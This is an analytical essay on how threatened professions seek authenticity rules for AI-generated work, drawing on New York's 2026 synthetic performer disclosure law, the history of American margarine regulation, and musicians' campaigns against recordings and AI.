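# How threatened professions shape AI authenticity rules

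## What authenticity rules are, and why a profession may seek them

An authenticity rule is a law, contract term, platform policy or certification that treats a thing differently according to whether a human or a machine made it. Such rules have multiplied since about 2022, when programs that produce pictures, prose, voices and video on request became cheap and good enough to sell. Photographers, illustrators, actors, musicians and writers, who earn their living from human work, have asked for many of them, usually arguing that the public has to be able to tell human work from machine work.

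One such rule came into force in New York on June 9, 2026. Anyone who makes an advertisement with a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated figure that seems human but matches no identifiable person, must now disclose this conspicuously or pay $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul told reporters that the law "protects consumers, respects our creative workforce" (Huamani, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, 2026). Its biggest supporter was SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors and broadcasters, and several advertising trade groups opposed it. The label could easily protect both viewers who might mistake an AI-generated figure for a human and actors whom advertisers would otherwise have hired, but it could protect neither group if nobody reads it.

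### Five kinds of rule, from mild to strict

A label is one of the gentler things a profession can ask for. Here are the main kinds, roughly in order of how much they restrict the people who use the machine:

- Voluntary marks for human-made work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, lets authors put a "Human Authored" logo on books they wrote themselves.
- Compulsory disclosure labels, such as New York's.
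- Consent rights over a voice or likeness. New York's Fashion Workers Act restricts AI replicas of a fashion model made without the model's express consent, according to the advertising agencies' trade body, the 4As, in *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*.
- Human-only rules, which shut AI work out of a contest, platform, credit or payment. The Recording Academy allows only human creators to compete for a Grammy.
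- Charges that push the price of the machine's product up toward the price of the human's. The clearest model is older than computers: from 1886 the US government taxed margarine, butter's cheap rival, at two cents a pound.

This order is only rough. A label has nearly the effect of a ban if buyers avoid labelled work, while a human-only rule for a single prize may leave the wider market untouched. Consent rights fit the scale worst, because they let a particular person either refuse a use or charge for permission. A fashion model who agrees to a digital replica, an AI-generated copy of her face and body, can collect a fee each time a brand uses it, but the colleague who would have had the next booking gets nothing.

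### Deception, consent and livelihood

Campaigners defend these rules with three arguments, and each could be true while the other two are false.

The deception claim is that audiences are misled. To support it, a campaigner needs evidence that people cannot tell generated content from the human equivalent, that they assume it is human unless told otherwise, and that the difference matters to them. Advertising lawyers call this last point materiality, meaning that a fact would affect a reasonable buyer's decision. A generated face in a skin cream advertisement is plausibly material because the cream was never used on it, but a generated pedestrian in the background probably isn't. Viewers already know that the happy family in an advertisement is played by paid actors, so anyone alleging deception has to identify a further false belief that using AI creates. If the remedy is a label, the campaigner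 should also have some evidence that people notice and understand labels.

The consent claim is that someone used a person's work, face or voice without permission. Proving it means showing that the copy is of that person and that they did not agree to it. It doesn't matter whether the copy fooled anyone, because even a perfectly labeled copy takes something from the person copied. On the day Hochul signed the label law, she also signed a consent law, which requires permission from heirs or executors before anyone uses a dead person's likeness commercially, according to BroadwayWorld's *NY Governor Kathy Hochul Signs Bills to Boost AI Transparency* (2025).

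The label law gives little support to the consent claim. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers only figures "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer", so by definition nobody's likeness is at stake. Performers answer that companies trained their models to make convincing faces on recordings of real actors without asking them. That may well be right, but showing it requires evidence about the training data, and a label on a finished commercial does nothing to remedy the lack of consent.

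The livelihood claim is that people lose work or pay. To support it, campaigners must show that hiring or fees in their trade fell more than they would have anyway, and give a reason to think the rule would reverse the fall. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors private over public regulation of AI, cites a Stanford paper in which employment of entry-level workers in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 percent while that of senior staff held steady, and adds that several later studies found modest effects or none. These general findings are weak evidence about a particular trade, such as acting in soap commercials. Even if campaigners prove a loss, customers may save in prices what the trade loses in fees, so campaigners must also explain why customers should forgo the saving.

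For labels, the livelihood claim depends on the deception claim. If viewers did not care whether a face was real, advertisers would print the notice and still not hire actors. A label preserves jobs only to the extent that audiences mind, or advertisers fear that they do, whereas a tax can preserve jobs even if audiences do not care.

In New York, supporters of the label bill mixed arguments about jobs, consent and deception from the start. The bill's official justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, rests on the viewer's ability to "distill fact from fiction". Its sponsor, Senator Michael Gianaris, said he wanted to stop workers "from having their likenesses deceptively replaced", which combines all three concerns, although the label bill alone doesn't cover anyone's likeness. His counterpart in the Assembly, Linda Rosenthal, spoke of AI "costing jobs and harming consumers in the process".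 LaborPress' *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA NY Office* credited the two new laws with mitigating "performance replacement" and preventing "consumer deception" in the same sentence. The union had earlier promoted S.6859 as part of its "AI labor guardrail legislation", and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8420A* (2025) lists S.6859 as the previous version of the label law.

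Combining these arguments is sensible politics, since each attracts supporters the others would miss. But people then start to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the rest. For example, they may cite a poll in which respondents say they hate being fooled to support a claim about who lost work.

### Why a small trade can beat a large public

The best-known explanation of why trades obtain favorable rules comes from the economist George Stigler. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Many of his colleagues at the time believed instead that governments regulate to correct market failures.

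Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy with campaign money, jobs for party members and help in getting out the vote. He listed four things an industry might want: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, fixed prices, and control over substitutes for what it sells. Authenticity rules mostly belong in the last category. One of Stigler's examples was the limits that American states put on truck weights in the 1930s. The limits were stricter in states where railroads ran short freight hauls, and trucks competed with trains on short routes.

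The following example illustrates the mechanism with invented figures, except for SAG-AFTRA's membership of about 160,000 and New York's population of roughly 20 million. Suppose a label rule led advertisers to hire actors for an extra $16 million of work a year, or $100 for the average union member, and added $20 million to the prices New Yorkers pay, or $1 each. The losses would exceed the gains by $4 million. Yet a member would have a reason to sign a petition for the rule, while a shopper would have no reason even to find out that the bill exists. By asking each member for $5, the union could raise $800,000 to persuade legislators. Shoppers could match that with four cents each, but they have no one to collect it.

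Stigler's evidence was weaker than his fame suggests. He also studied occupational licensing, expecting states to license a trade earlier where it was larger and more urban, but he conceded that the results were "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese point out that someone who thinks licensing serves the public could predict much the same pattern, because a license that screens out bad dentists does the most good where there are many dentists and patients.

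New York also differs from the model. The shoppers in the example had nobody to speak for them, but the label's real opponents were advertisers and broadcasters, who are rich and well organized. Like the label's supporters, they were a small group with a lot at stake.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and the boundaries of a trade

Most legislators would be embarrassed to restrict a trade's rivals just because the trade asked. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains how a trade can get such restrictions anyway. Some American states made bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the laws too, because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could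 state in public, and both groups got what they wanted.

Yandle had seen something similar in Washington, where he had expected companies to resent costly regulations but found that some feared he would remove them. He concluded that industry and labor want regulators to protect them "from competition, from technological change" and from losses that threaten profits and jobs. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* he called the idea "perhaps novel but crude". It is crude in treating the bootleggers, who profit from a rule, and the Baptists, who defend it on moral grounds, as separate groups. Many members of an actors' union sincerely object to passing off a computed face as a human one, so the same people may fill both roles. Sorting campaigners into the greedy and the principled will therefore often fail, and it is more useful to ask whether the principled argument would justify the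 rule if nobody's income depended on it.

The campaigners also seem to care about more than money. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as groups competing for jurisdictions, or recognized claims to do certain kinds of work. A profession keeps its jurisdiction only by keeping neighboring groups out. In the United States, people in private distress once took their troubles to the clergy, until neurologists and then psychiatrists claimed such troubles as medical. Groups press these claims before legislatures and courts, in front of the public, and in the workplace, where the boundaries tend to be less clear than the official ones. New technology creates some tasks and makes others easy, and neighboring groups then compete over who does the work.

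Abbott's account explains campaigns that Stigler's would not predict. A photography contest that bars generated pictures shifts very little income, but it helps define what counts as a photograph, and photographers may reasonably think that everything else follows from that definition. Abbott's account needs one adjustment, because he wrote about rival groups of people and software holds no jurisdiction. The photographers' rivals are the marketing manager who types a description and gets in a minute what a studio used to deliver in a week, and the company that sells her the program.

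### When the interested party is right

A rule that benefits the people who asked for it may still be a good rule. Carrigan and Coglianese criticize Stigler for assuming, without showing, that private and public interests conflict. If each New Yorker in the invented example above would gladly pay $2 a year to know which faces in advertisements are real, the rule leaves each of them a dollar better off, while the union's petition and its $800,000 stay the same. How hard a profession lobbies depends on what its members stand to gain, so it is no guide to how much everyone else benefits.

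Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the middle position of Sam Peltzman, the economist who turned Stigler's theory into a formal model. In his view, rules that do protect health or safety can also favor established firms, because large firms can more easily afford to comply. One of his examples is the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. The same statute can protect both the public and the incumbents, the people or firms already earning a living in a market when a rival arrives, and how much it protects each has to be worked out case by case.

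The industries these rules would regulate lobby as well. In *NY Legislature Passes the Nation's First Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill*, the 4As attacked the New York bill for "injecting compliance uncertainty into the advertising process". That may be true, but agencies that hope to save on casting have reason to object either way. The state's broadcasters did better by negotiating. Their association, NYSBA, told members in *Governor Hochul Signs "Synthetic Performers" AI Legislation Into Law With Broadcast Protections* (2025) that it had been "very much involved in crafting the legislation" and that audio-only advertisements, the kind radio sells, were exempt. That exemption is hard to justify as consumer protection, since a listener can mistake a generated voice for a person at least as easily as a viewer can mistake a generated face for a real one.

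AI companies have argued both for and against rules. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Yandle wrote in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* that the appeal might be altruistic, but he also saw a potential "bootlegger", someone who supports regulation for private gain, since a company that helps set the standards can be protected by them.

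In *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson generalizes that worry. He argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches incumbents. He draws on Stigler, and on Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organize more easily than large ones. One of his examples is a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed attendants for elevators in cities of more than 50,000 people. By 1902 the operators' union in St. Paul had signed up 90 percent of the city's elevator men, was assuring the public that they would benefit too, and planned to press next for a ban on unlicensed operators. Dickinson acknowledges that early elevators injured and killed people, so the claim of a public benefit had some basis.

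His alternative is to rely on general law: "Fraud is still fraud." In advertising, that would mean using the existing bans on deceptive claims against the skin cream company and leaving the car company alone. The approach is attractive when the deception claim is strong and there are few cases. It works less well when generated faces are everywhere, because someone has to bring each case and prove materiality, which a label makes unnecessary.

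By incumbents, Dickinson mainly means companies like Google and Facebook, not actors. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson about such companies, arguing that the industry itself is behind the campaign against regulation. Its researchers note that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months, and that much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI developers, until the governor vetoed it. Dickinson worries that powerful companies will write rules for themselves and AI Now that they will block rules, but a company with enough lobbyists can do both, depending on the bill.

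## Dairy farmers and margarine, 1877 to 1950

Margarine competed with butter in the 1870s much as generated pictures now compete with stock photography. It was cheaper, close enough to butter for many purposes, and easy to pass off as the original. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented it in the late 1860s after Napoleon III offered a prize for a cheap butter substitute for the navy and the poor. He pressed the soft oil out of beef fat and churned it with milk. A New York company began making it in 1873. Manufacturers usually colored it yellow, often with the same dyes that dairies put in butter.

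### Out of the same tub

Many grocers sold margarine as butter, or at butter's price. Wiest's *The Butter Industry in the United States* (1916) cites 1884 testimony to a New York Senate committee that some shops charged 20 cents a pound for oleomargarine, as Americans then called it, while others charged up to 45 cents for "butterine", "all out of the same tub". Shoppers who paid 45 cents presumably thought they were getting something better.

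At first, some farmers objected only to margarine being sold as butter. In 1877 Eastburn Reeder, a butter maker on Pennsylvania's Board of Agriculture, wrote that if margarine factories could match or beat butter, their product should fetch as high a price. Dewees (1939), *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine*, a US Department of Agriculture survey, quotes his one condition, that "they shall not be allowed to sell their goods under our name". A disclosure label would have resolved this objection, which was purely about deception.

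New York passed the first state margarine law in 1877. Its title cited both "the protection of dairymen" and the prevention of deception in butter sales. Wiest dates Maryland's law to 1878, and Pennsylvania passed one at about the same time. These laws did little because no official had the job of enforcing them. New York created a dairy commissioner in 1884, but the same act banned margarine, so nobody learned whether enforcing a labeling rule would have been enough. Dewees counted 24 states with margarine laws by May 1886, of which 17 regulated the product and 7 banned it.

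### Two cents a pound, and no yellow

The federal Oleomargarine Act of August 1886 taxed margarine at two cents a pound and charged yearly fees of $600 to manufacturers, $480 to wholesalers and $48 to retailers. Its supporters openly argued that it would protect dairy farmers' livelihoods. The House Committee on Agriculture warned that four to five million people in dairying would have to abandon it unless Congress relieved them of "ruinous competition". Senator Warner Miller of New York, the sponsor, told colleagues that he did not seek much revenue and wanted the government to "take absolute control of this manufacture", according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*.

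The act also defined butter as a product of milk or cream "with or without additional coloring matter", so dairies could go on dyeing pale winter butter to look like the richer summer kind. If the objection to yellow dye was that it misled people about what they were eating, the objection also applied to winter butter, though less strongly.

Margarine output rose despite the tax, from about 21 million pounds in 1887 to 107 million in 1900. New Jersey seems to have been the first state to forbid margarine dyed to look like butter, in 1886, and such laws became common after 1893. Five states went further and required sellers to dye it pink: New Hampshire in 1885, then Vermont, Minnesota, West Virginia and South Dakota.

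Sources disagree about how many states restricted margarine's color by 1898. Lane (2022), in *Stomping the Margarine*, gives 32 of the 45, while Smithsonian Magazine says 26 banned yellow margarine. The lower figure is more likely right. Dewees, citing a Senate report of 1900–01, says that more than half the states had such laws by 1902, which fits 26 better than 32, and she gives 32 as the count for 1939. Smithsonian Magazine treats the states that required pink margarine separately, which may account for part of the gap.

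### Why a state could ban yellow but not require pink

The first big case, *Powell v. Pennsylvania*, concerned a total ban. Powell, a grocer in Harrisburg, sold two cases of margarine to a buyer who knew what they were. Each package was labeled "Oleomargarine Butter" in half-inch letters. Pennsylvania prosecuted him anyway under its 1885 ban, and the trial judge refused to hear evidence that the food was wholesome. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his $100 fine in 1888. Justice Harlan wrote that the legislature had judged a ban necessary to protect health and prevent fraud, and that anyone who thought it oppressive should appeal "to the legislature, or to the ballot-box". Margarine sellers had little hope of winning there, because dairy farmers had more votes. Justice Field, dissenting, quoted New York judges who had struck down a similar ban because people too poor for dairy butter would have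 to "eat their bread unbuttered".

Powell had relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of liberty and property. Later defendants had more success with the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. A state could not shut out a lawful product from elsewhere, but it could protect its people from fraud, so the outcome depended on whether a color law excluded margarine or prevented fraud.

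In *Plumley v. Massachusetts* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a state law that banned margarine made "in imitation of yellow butter" but allowed it to be sold without added color. The seller had complied with every federal and state labeling rule, but Justice Harlan reasoned that the dye deceived buyers "who do not closely scrutinize the label". Chief Justice Fuller and two colleagues dissented. Fuller wrote that labels already protected the public and that makers colored margarine for the same reason dairies colored butter, to make it more attractive. He also quoted a Massachusetts judge who asked whether a state could keep out cotton cloth that looked like wool.

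Four years later, in *Collins v. New Hampshire* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction under a New Hampshire law that required margarine to be colored pink. An agent of Swift & Co., the Chicago meatpackers, had sold a ten-pound package in Manchester that met the state's labeling rules but was not pink. The justices reasoned that the law in effect banned margarine, because it forced sellers to adulterate their product with an unnatural color and would lead to "a positive and absolute refusal to purchase the article at any price". They added that a state able to require pink could as easily require an offensive smell. The same day, in *Schollenberger v. Pennsylvania*, the Court held that a state could not keep out margarine sold in its original package from another state. The federal tax that dairy farmers had supported in 1886 helped to defeat their state bans, because the justices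 took it as evidence that margarine was a lawful article of trade.

An honest seller who obeyed the Massachusetts law could still sell margarine in its natural state and hope that people bought it, while New Hampshire made him color it pink, which guaranteed that they would not. The distinction is sensible, but the justices drew it more sharply than the facts allowed. Some margarine was yellowish before anyone dyed it, and Fuller read the Massachusetts law as banning that too. The majority in Plumley also did not ask how many people would refuse white margarine even when they knew what they were buying.

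### Ten cents against a quarter of a cent

After these defeats, the National Dairy Union proposed using the tax code against yellow margarine. From 1902, the federal tax was ten cents a pound on artificially colored margarine and a quarter of a cent on uncolored. Congress also made margarine subject to each state's laws as soon as it arrived, so sellers could no longer avoid those laws by keeping it in its original package. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in the McCray case of 1904, saying that judges could not strike down a tax just because they found it oppressive.

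Prices from 1916 show how heavy the tax on yellow margarine was. In Minneapolis and St. Paul, high-grade margarine cost 26 cents a pound and butter 40, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota's Margarine Battles, 1885–1975*. A maker who passed on the full tax would have had to charge about 36 cents for the same margarine in yellow, which would have lost most of its price advantage over butter.

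Margarine production fell from 126 million pounds in 1902 to 50 million in 1904, and more than nine-tenths of what remained was uncolored. The tax was probably not the only cause. Wiest points out that butter was cheap in those two years, and margarine production recovered to 141 million pounds by 1914 as butter prices rose.

Part of that recovery came from evasion. Manufacturers found that peanut, soybean and mustard oils gave a yellow tint while counting as ingredients, so the margarine was taxed at only a quarter of a cent. Grocers also bought white margarine at 12 to 15 cents, dyed it in the back of the store and sold it as butter for 25 to 40 cents. In 1911 the federal tax commissioner reported almost 2,000 violations in a year and blamed the two-rate tax for "fraud on the public to an extent not generally dreamed of". He wanted a flat rate of two cents. His office had to enforce the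 law, so he had his own reasons for wanting a simpler one, but his argument is convincing, because a law meant to stop people from passing off margarine as butter had made doing so more profitable.

### Why the rules outlived the fraud

Stigler's evidence on licensing could not distinguish private capture from public protection, but the later history of margarine can. If the rules existed to stop fraud, they should have loosened as fraud faded. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found by 1926 that nobody had passed off margarine as butter in the state for many years. But between 1929 and 1935 about half the states imposed new taxes on margarine, and by 1939 nine taxed even the uncolored kind, at 5 to 15 cents a pound. Wisconsin began charging manufacturers $1,000 a year in 1931, and its factories, which had made nine million pounds in the year to June 1930, soon made none. Dewees reports that supporters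 of the new taxes openly said the aim was to protect dairying.

The economist Ruth Dupré (1999) compared Canadian and American margarine policy in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* and found that Canada's was stricter and lasted longer, though historians already considered the American policy remarkably severe. She explains the strictness with the interest-group theory of government, the tradition to which Stigler's work belongs. Canada banned all margarine from 1886 to 1948, except for a period around the First World War when butter ran short, and Quebec continued to ban yellow margarine until 2008, according to Classic City News.

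The end of the American laws also fits that theory. In 1933 coconut oil supplied 75 percent of the fat in American margarine, so few American farmers had much stake in it. Congress then taxed imported coconut oil, and 14 states taxed margarine that contained foreign oils. Manufacturers switched to cottonseed and soybean oil, and by 1937 domestic vegetable oils made up almost 65 percent of the total. Cotton and soybean growers now had a reason to want margarine to sell, and farmers were no longer united against it. President Truman signed the repeal of the federal taxes on March 16, 1950. American Heritage's *Time Machine* (2025) calls the old law "a fair trade regulation degenerating into simple protectionism".

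The states took longer to lift their restrictions. Wisconsin banned yellow margarine until 1967. Minnesota banned all margarine in 1885, required it to be dyed pink in 1891, and banned imitations of yellow butter in 1905. After its supreme court struck down the 1905 ban, the state passed a rule in 1913 that all margarine be at least "fifty-five percent of white" by a federal measurement. It legalized yellow margarine in 1963 and stopped taxing margarine in 1975.

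### What the dairy side got right

Wiest believed the force behind the laws was "not ethical but economic", but he still found much justification for them, with good reason. Early factories may have used foul ingredients. A contractor who removed dead horses in Brooklyn reportedly said that some of the oil he made from them went to margarine makers, though manufacturers denied that they could hide tainted fat. The 1886 act had federal chemists test margarine for harmful ingredients, and by 1916 Wiest could write that manufacturers no longer used them. New York's dairy commissioner also pursued people who watered milk. The 1902 act put the same ten-cent tax on adulterated butter, so even that law was not wholly one-sided.

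The farmers' best argument concerned price. Pennsylvania's dairy and food commissioner said in 1914 that keeping margarine pale stopped its price from rising toward butter's, so people who wanted margarine were getting it relatively cheaper than before and buying more. If he was right, the rule protected margarine eaters as well as butter eaters. By 1948, in an article that Click Americana reprints, the margarine makers' association conceded that there had been some attempts at fraud in the 1890s but insisted that pure food laws had since made such fraud impossible.

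All this justifies inspection, labels and officials to enforce them, but not the tax of two cents on a package already marked "oleomargarine", and still less the taxes of the 1930s on white margarine that nobody was passing off as butter. The ban on yellow margarine is harder to judge, because restaurant diners see the color of their food but not the label on the package. A few weeks before Minnesota legalized yellow margarine, inspectors caught a Minneapolis restaurant serving lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, with a mixture of melted butter and yellow margarine.

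### A label that informs and a mark that repels

An informative label changes the choices only of buyers who would otherwise be mistaken about the product, while a stigma also deters buyers who know what it is. New Hampshire's law required half-inch lettering on the tub and a printed label with every smaller portion, and a shopper who wanted cheap margarine could read both and still buy it. Pink dye was a stigma because it gave that shopper no new information and made the margarine unappetizing.

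By this test, requiring margarine to be white did some of each, and we know something about the buyers it put off. In the 1910s manufacturers began supplying yellow dye with white margarine, and for decades families kneaded it in at home. One man in Lane's account recalled that this took about ten minutes. Harlan had written in Plumley that dye could make margarine more appealing only by deluding customers into thinking it was butter. He was wrong about these families, who knew they had bought margarine and still wanted it yellow.

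## Musicians, from the 1930 campaign against recordings to streaming in 2026

Unlike butter makers, who could say that grocers were fooling people, cinema musicians could not say that recorded sound deceived anyone. Until the late 1920s films were silent, and cinemas hired a pianist or an orchestra to play along. After *The Jazz Singer* (1927) the music came with the film, and anyone in the audience could see the empty pit. When the musicians asked the public for help, they had to make people care about a difference they could already see.

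### Half a million dollars against a robot

In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the instrumentalists' union in the United States and Canada, founded the Music Defense League, which spent over $500,000 on newspaper advertisements, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. The advertisements' villain was a robot that pushed instruments through a meat grinder, failed to soothe a baby representing the audience of the future, and pestered the muse like an unwelcome suitor. Readers could mail a coupon to join the demand for "Living Music in the theatre".

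One advertisement complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied thousands of theatres. The complaint concerned musicians' livelihoods, though the League presented it as a worry about where new talent would come from. The League's main argument was that recordings weren't real music, and it put the word "music" in quotation marks when referring to them. Joseph Weber, the union's president, predicted in 1931 that the public would tire of mechanical music and "want the real thing".

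He was wrong, and the cinemas did not bring their orchestras back. But the campaign's failure is weaker evidence about public taste than it seems, because no cinema offered talking pictures with live accompaniment, and people who missed the orchestra could protest only by giving up the talkies. Cinema owners saved the musicians' wages at every showing, however many customers had mailed the coupon. A disclosure label would not have helped the musicians, because audiences already knew the music was recorded.

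The League also spoke for only one side of an old dispute among musicians. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) describes how American musicians of the 1880s disagreed about whether they were artists or workers. In 1887 their national league voted down a resolution calling them "laborers in the field of music". Delegates came to its conventions in silk hats and Prince Albert coats, and called their opponents "stove polishers". The side that saw musicians as workers won, and in 1896 it founded the AFM as part of the American Federation of Labor. In 1930 the union argued, as the national league had, that musicians were artists, but in 1942 it went on strike.

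### Twenty-seven months without records

On August 1, 1942, James Petrillo, who had succeeded Weber two years earlier, forbade AFM members to record for commercial sale until the record companies agreed to pay royalties on recorded performances. He could do this because the union decided who worked. Leiter writes that a musician outside it normally could not earn a living by playing, and that an employer on its "unfair list" could not hire musicians.

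The companies expected the ban, so they stockpiled recordings in the weeks before it and then searched their back catalogues for possible hits, according to the University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*. This sustained them for a while, but by 1943 Decca and Capitol, then smaller labels, had settled. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. President Roosevelt wrote to the union that "what you regard as your loss will be your country's gain", but Petrillo continued the ban.

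Under the settlement, the companies paid a royalty on recordings into a union fund, the Recording and Transcription Fund. Petrillo won this without having to convince listeners that records were inferior. Like the margarine tax, the royalty was a charge on the competing product, but a private contract imposed it and the money went to the trade instead of the Treasury.

The ban cost the strikers millions of dollars in wages, according to Berliner's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016). It may also have hurt the big bands, which declined after the war while singers and small jazz combos prospered, though the war itself had made large touring bands hard to run.

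### Congress steps in

Unlike the dairy farmers, the musicians had won without help from Congress, which then took away some of their power. The Lea Act of 1946 made it a crime to coerce broadcasters into hiring more people than they needed or into paying for the right to use records. Leiter traces the law to a dispute over Interlochen, a music camp in Michigan whose student orchestra Petrillo had kept off network radio. The students were sympathetic victims, but the broadcasters, who did not want to hire extra musicians, gained at least as much from the law. The case fits Yandle's pattern of bootleggers and Baptists, with both on the side of the firms that had the new technology.

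The Supreme Court upheld the Lea Act in 1947. That year Congress also passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which made the Recording and Transcription Fund illegal by barring most employer payments into funds that a union controlled alone. Petrillo called a second recording ban on January 1, 1948. It ended on December 14 with a replacement fund, the Music Performance Trust Fund. The royalties continued, but an independent trustee now spent them, largely on free public concerts.

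### Who got the money

The musicians who played on the records did not. Berliner, a New York session player who later held office in an association of recording musicians, wrote his article to rebut a union lawyer's claim that musicians owed Petrillo "a huge debt". By his account, most of the money went to tens of thousands of small-town members who had supposedly lost work to recordings, and the great majority of them earned their living outside music. He cites a 1956 *Reader's Digest* article reporting that 179,000 people shared $2,080,000 in 1955, an average of $11.60 each.

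Berliner belongs to the group that lost out, and his tone shows it. The fund was a reasonable idea for anyone who thinks displaced workers deserve compensation, because a record played in a thousand dance halls took work from musicians who had no part in making it. But $11.60 a year was too little to compensate anyone for a lost job, and most of the recipients had not lost one.

The politics were also the opposite of Stigler's model, in which small groups beat large ones. A few well-paid recording players lost to many part-timers because the part-timers' locals sent delegates to the conventions that elected Petrillo. Berliner says that members in the big cities widely believed Petrillo used the fund to get re-elected.

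The worst of these arrangements was the one Petrillo got from the four television networks in 1951, which required producers to pay 5 percent of a show's budget into the trust fund before hiring any musicians. Producers who hired none owed nothing, so the fee penalized the hiring that the union wanted. By 1955, according to Berliner, 80 percent of the shows were using recorded library music from overseas.

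Recording musicians in Los Angeles, with a few from New York, sued the AFM and founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. In July 1958 the Guild won the right to bargain for television musicians. It gave up the 5 percent fee in exchange for a guarantee of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes. The AFM took the breakaway musicians back in 1961 on terms that included a vote on their own contracts and half of the trust fund's money for the people who had made the records.

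Petrillo's idea survives in a contract that covers singers. If a record label releases a purely synthetic vocal, one that copies no particular singer, it must pay the streaming royalties into a common fund for singers, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025). Under the same contract, a label that uses a digital replica needs the singer's consent and must pay the singer.

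### "If A.I. learns, we should earn!"

The AFM's own dispute over AI grew out of a lawsuit it was not part of. In 2024 Universal and Warner, two of the three biggest record companies, sued Suno and Udio, which generate songs from typed descriptions, for copying recordings without permission. Both labels settled with Udio in 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Musicians shortchanged by AI deals with labels, lawsuit alleges*. The article also reports that Warner announced a partnership with Suno that November, while Universal's case against Suno continued. The labels were compensated for past copying and licensed large parts of their catalogues, but the union says its members got none of the money.

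The US musicians' union sued Universal and Warner on June 5, 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music*. The case depends on Article 21 of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, the union's contract with the major labels. Under the union's reading, described in the same publication's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*, a label must notify the union and pay the musicians when it uses their recordings for a purpose the contract doesn't cover. The union says that training an AI model is such a purpose.

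In August the labels asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Article 21 sets no pay scale for AI and that the two sides should settle the matter through bargaining, according to Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*. The union replied in September that the labels had called AI a danger to human creators when they sued Suno and Udio, but now said they owed those creators nothing. This is a fair point about the labels' sincerity, but it doesn't settle what Article 21 means. The judge had not ruled by mid-September. If the judge lets the case proceed, the labels could have to disclose their AI deals, which would help the union in its contract talks as well as in court.

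Those talks had been going on for most of the year. The contract expired on January 31, 2026, but the old rates were to run until July 31, according to *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*, a page from the AFM's Toronto local, TMA 149. On March 11 the union rallied in Times Square with the slogan "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" (Elsila, *Musicians Take On A.I*, 2026). On October 20 it launched a public campaign, "Human Made, Human Paid", with a petition and demands for consent, credit and compensation. Under the contract terms described in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *'Human Made, Human Paid'*, musicians could refuse to let a label use their work for training, would get credit when it did, and would share in the licensing money.

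Negotiations with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume on November 3. No public report of an agreement had appeared by early December.

All three demands rest on the consent claim. None depends on listeners being unable to tell a generated song from a human one, and the campaign doesn't ask for anything to be labeled. The American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made, Human Paid* says that the union is "not here to fight technology", much as Weber said in 1931 that he was not against scientific development. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), from a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, adds the legal argument that a record label may own the copyright in a recording without owning the performer's right to control the use of their identity. That argument helps a singer with a famous voice much more than a session bassist whom no listener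 could name, and the bassist's best hope is probably the contract.

The union has less leverage now than Petrillo had. He could withhold new performances, and after two years even the biggest record companies needed them. AI companies also want old performances, and the labels already have tens of thousands of hours of recordings by AFM members. A strike in 2026 would not take those recordings away from the labels. It might push them toward generated music, as Petrillo's television fee pushed producers toward foreign recordings.

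### The musicians who want AI tracks off the services

United Musicians and Allied Workers, a group that campaigns for better streaming pay, published a very different list on October 12, 2026. United Musicians and Allied Workers' *UMAW's Statement on Gen AI Music and Streaming Platforms* makes these demands:

- Every level of the industry, from software developers to retailers, must label generated music.
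- Streaming services must reject generated tracks outright.
- Congress must pass the Living Wage for Musicians Act, which would make the services pay recording artists directly, and only human ones.

The group says its aim is to "safeguard and properly compensate human labor", so its claim is mainly about livelihood. The last two demands are human-only rules. The first, labeling, sounds like a remedy for deception, but the group calls it a basic obligation and offers no evidence that anyone is misled. The statement also raises consent by defining generated music as the work of systems trained on existing music without permission. Read literally, that definition excludes songs from a fully licensed model, though they would compete with human musicians just as much and I would guess the group wants them banned too.

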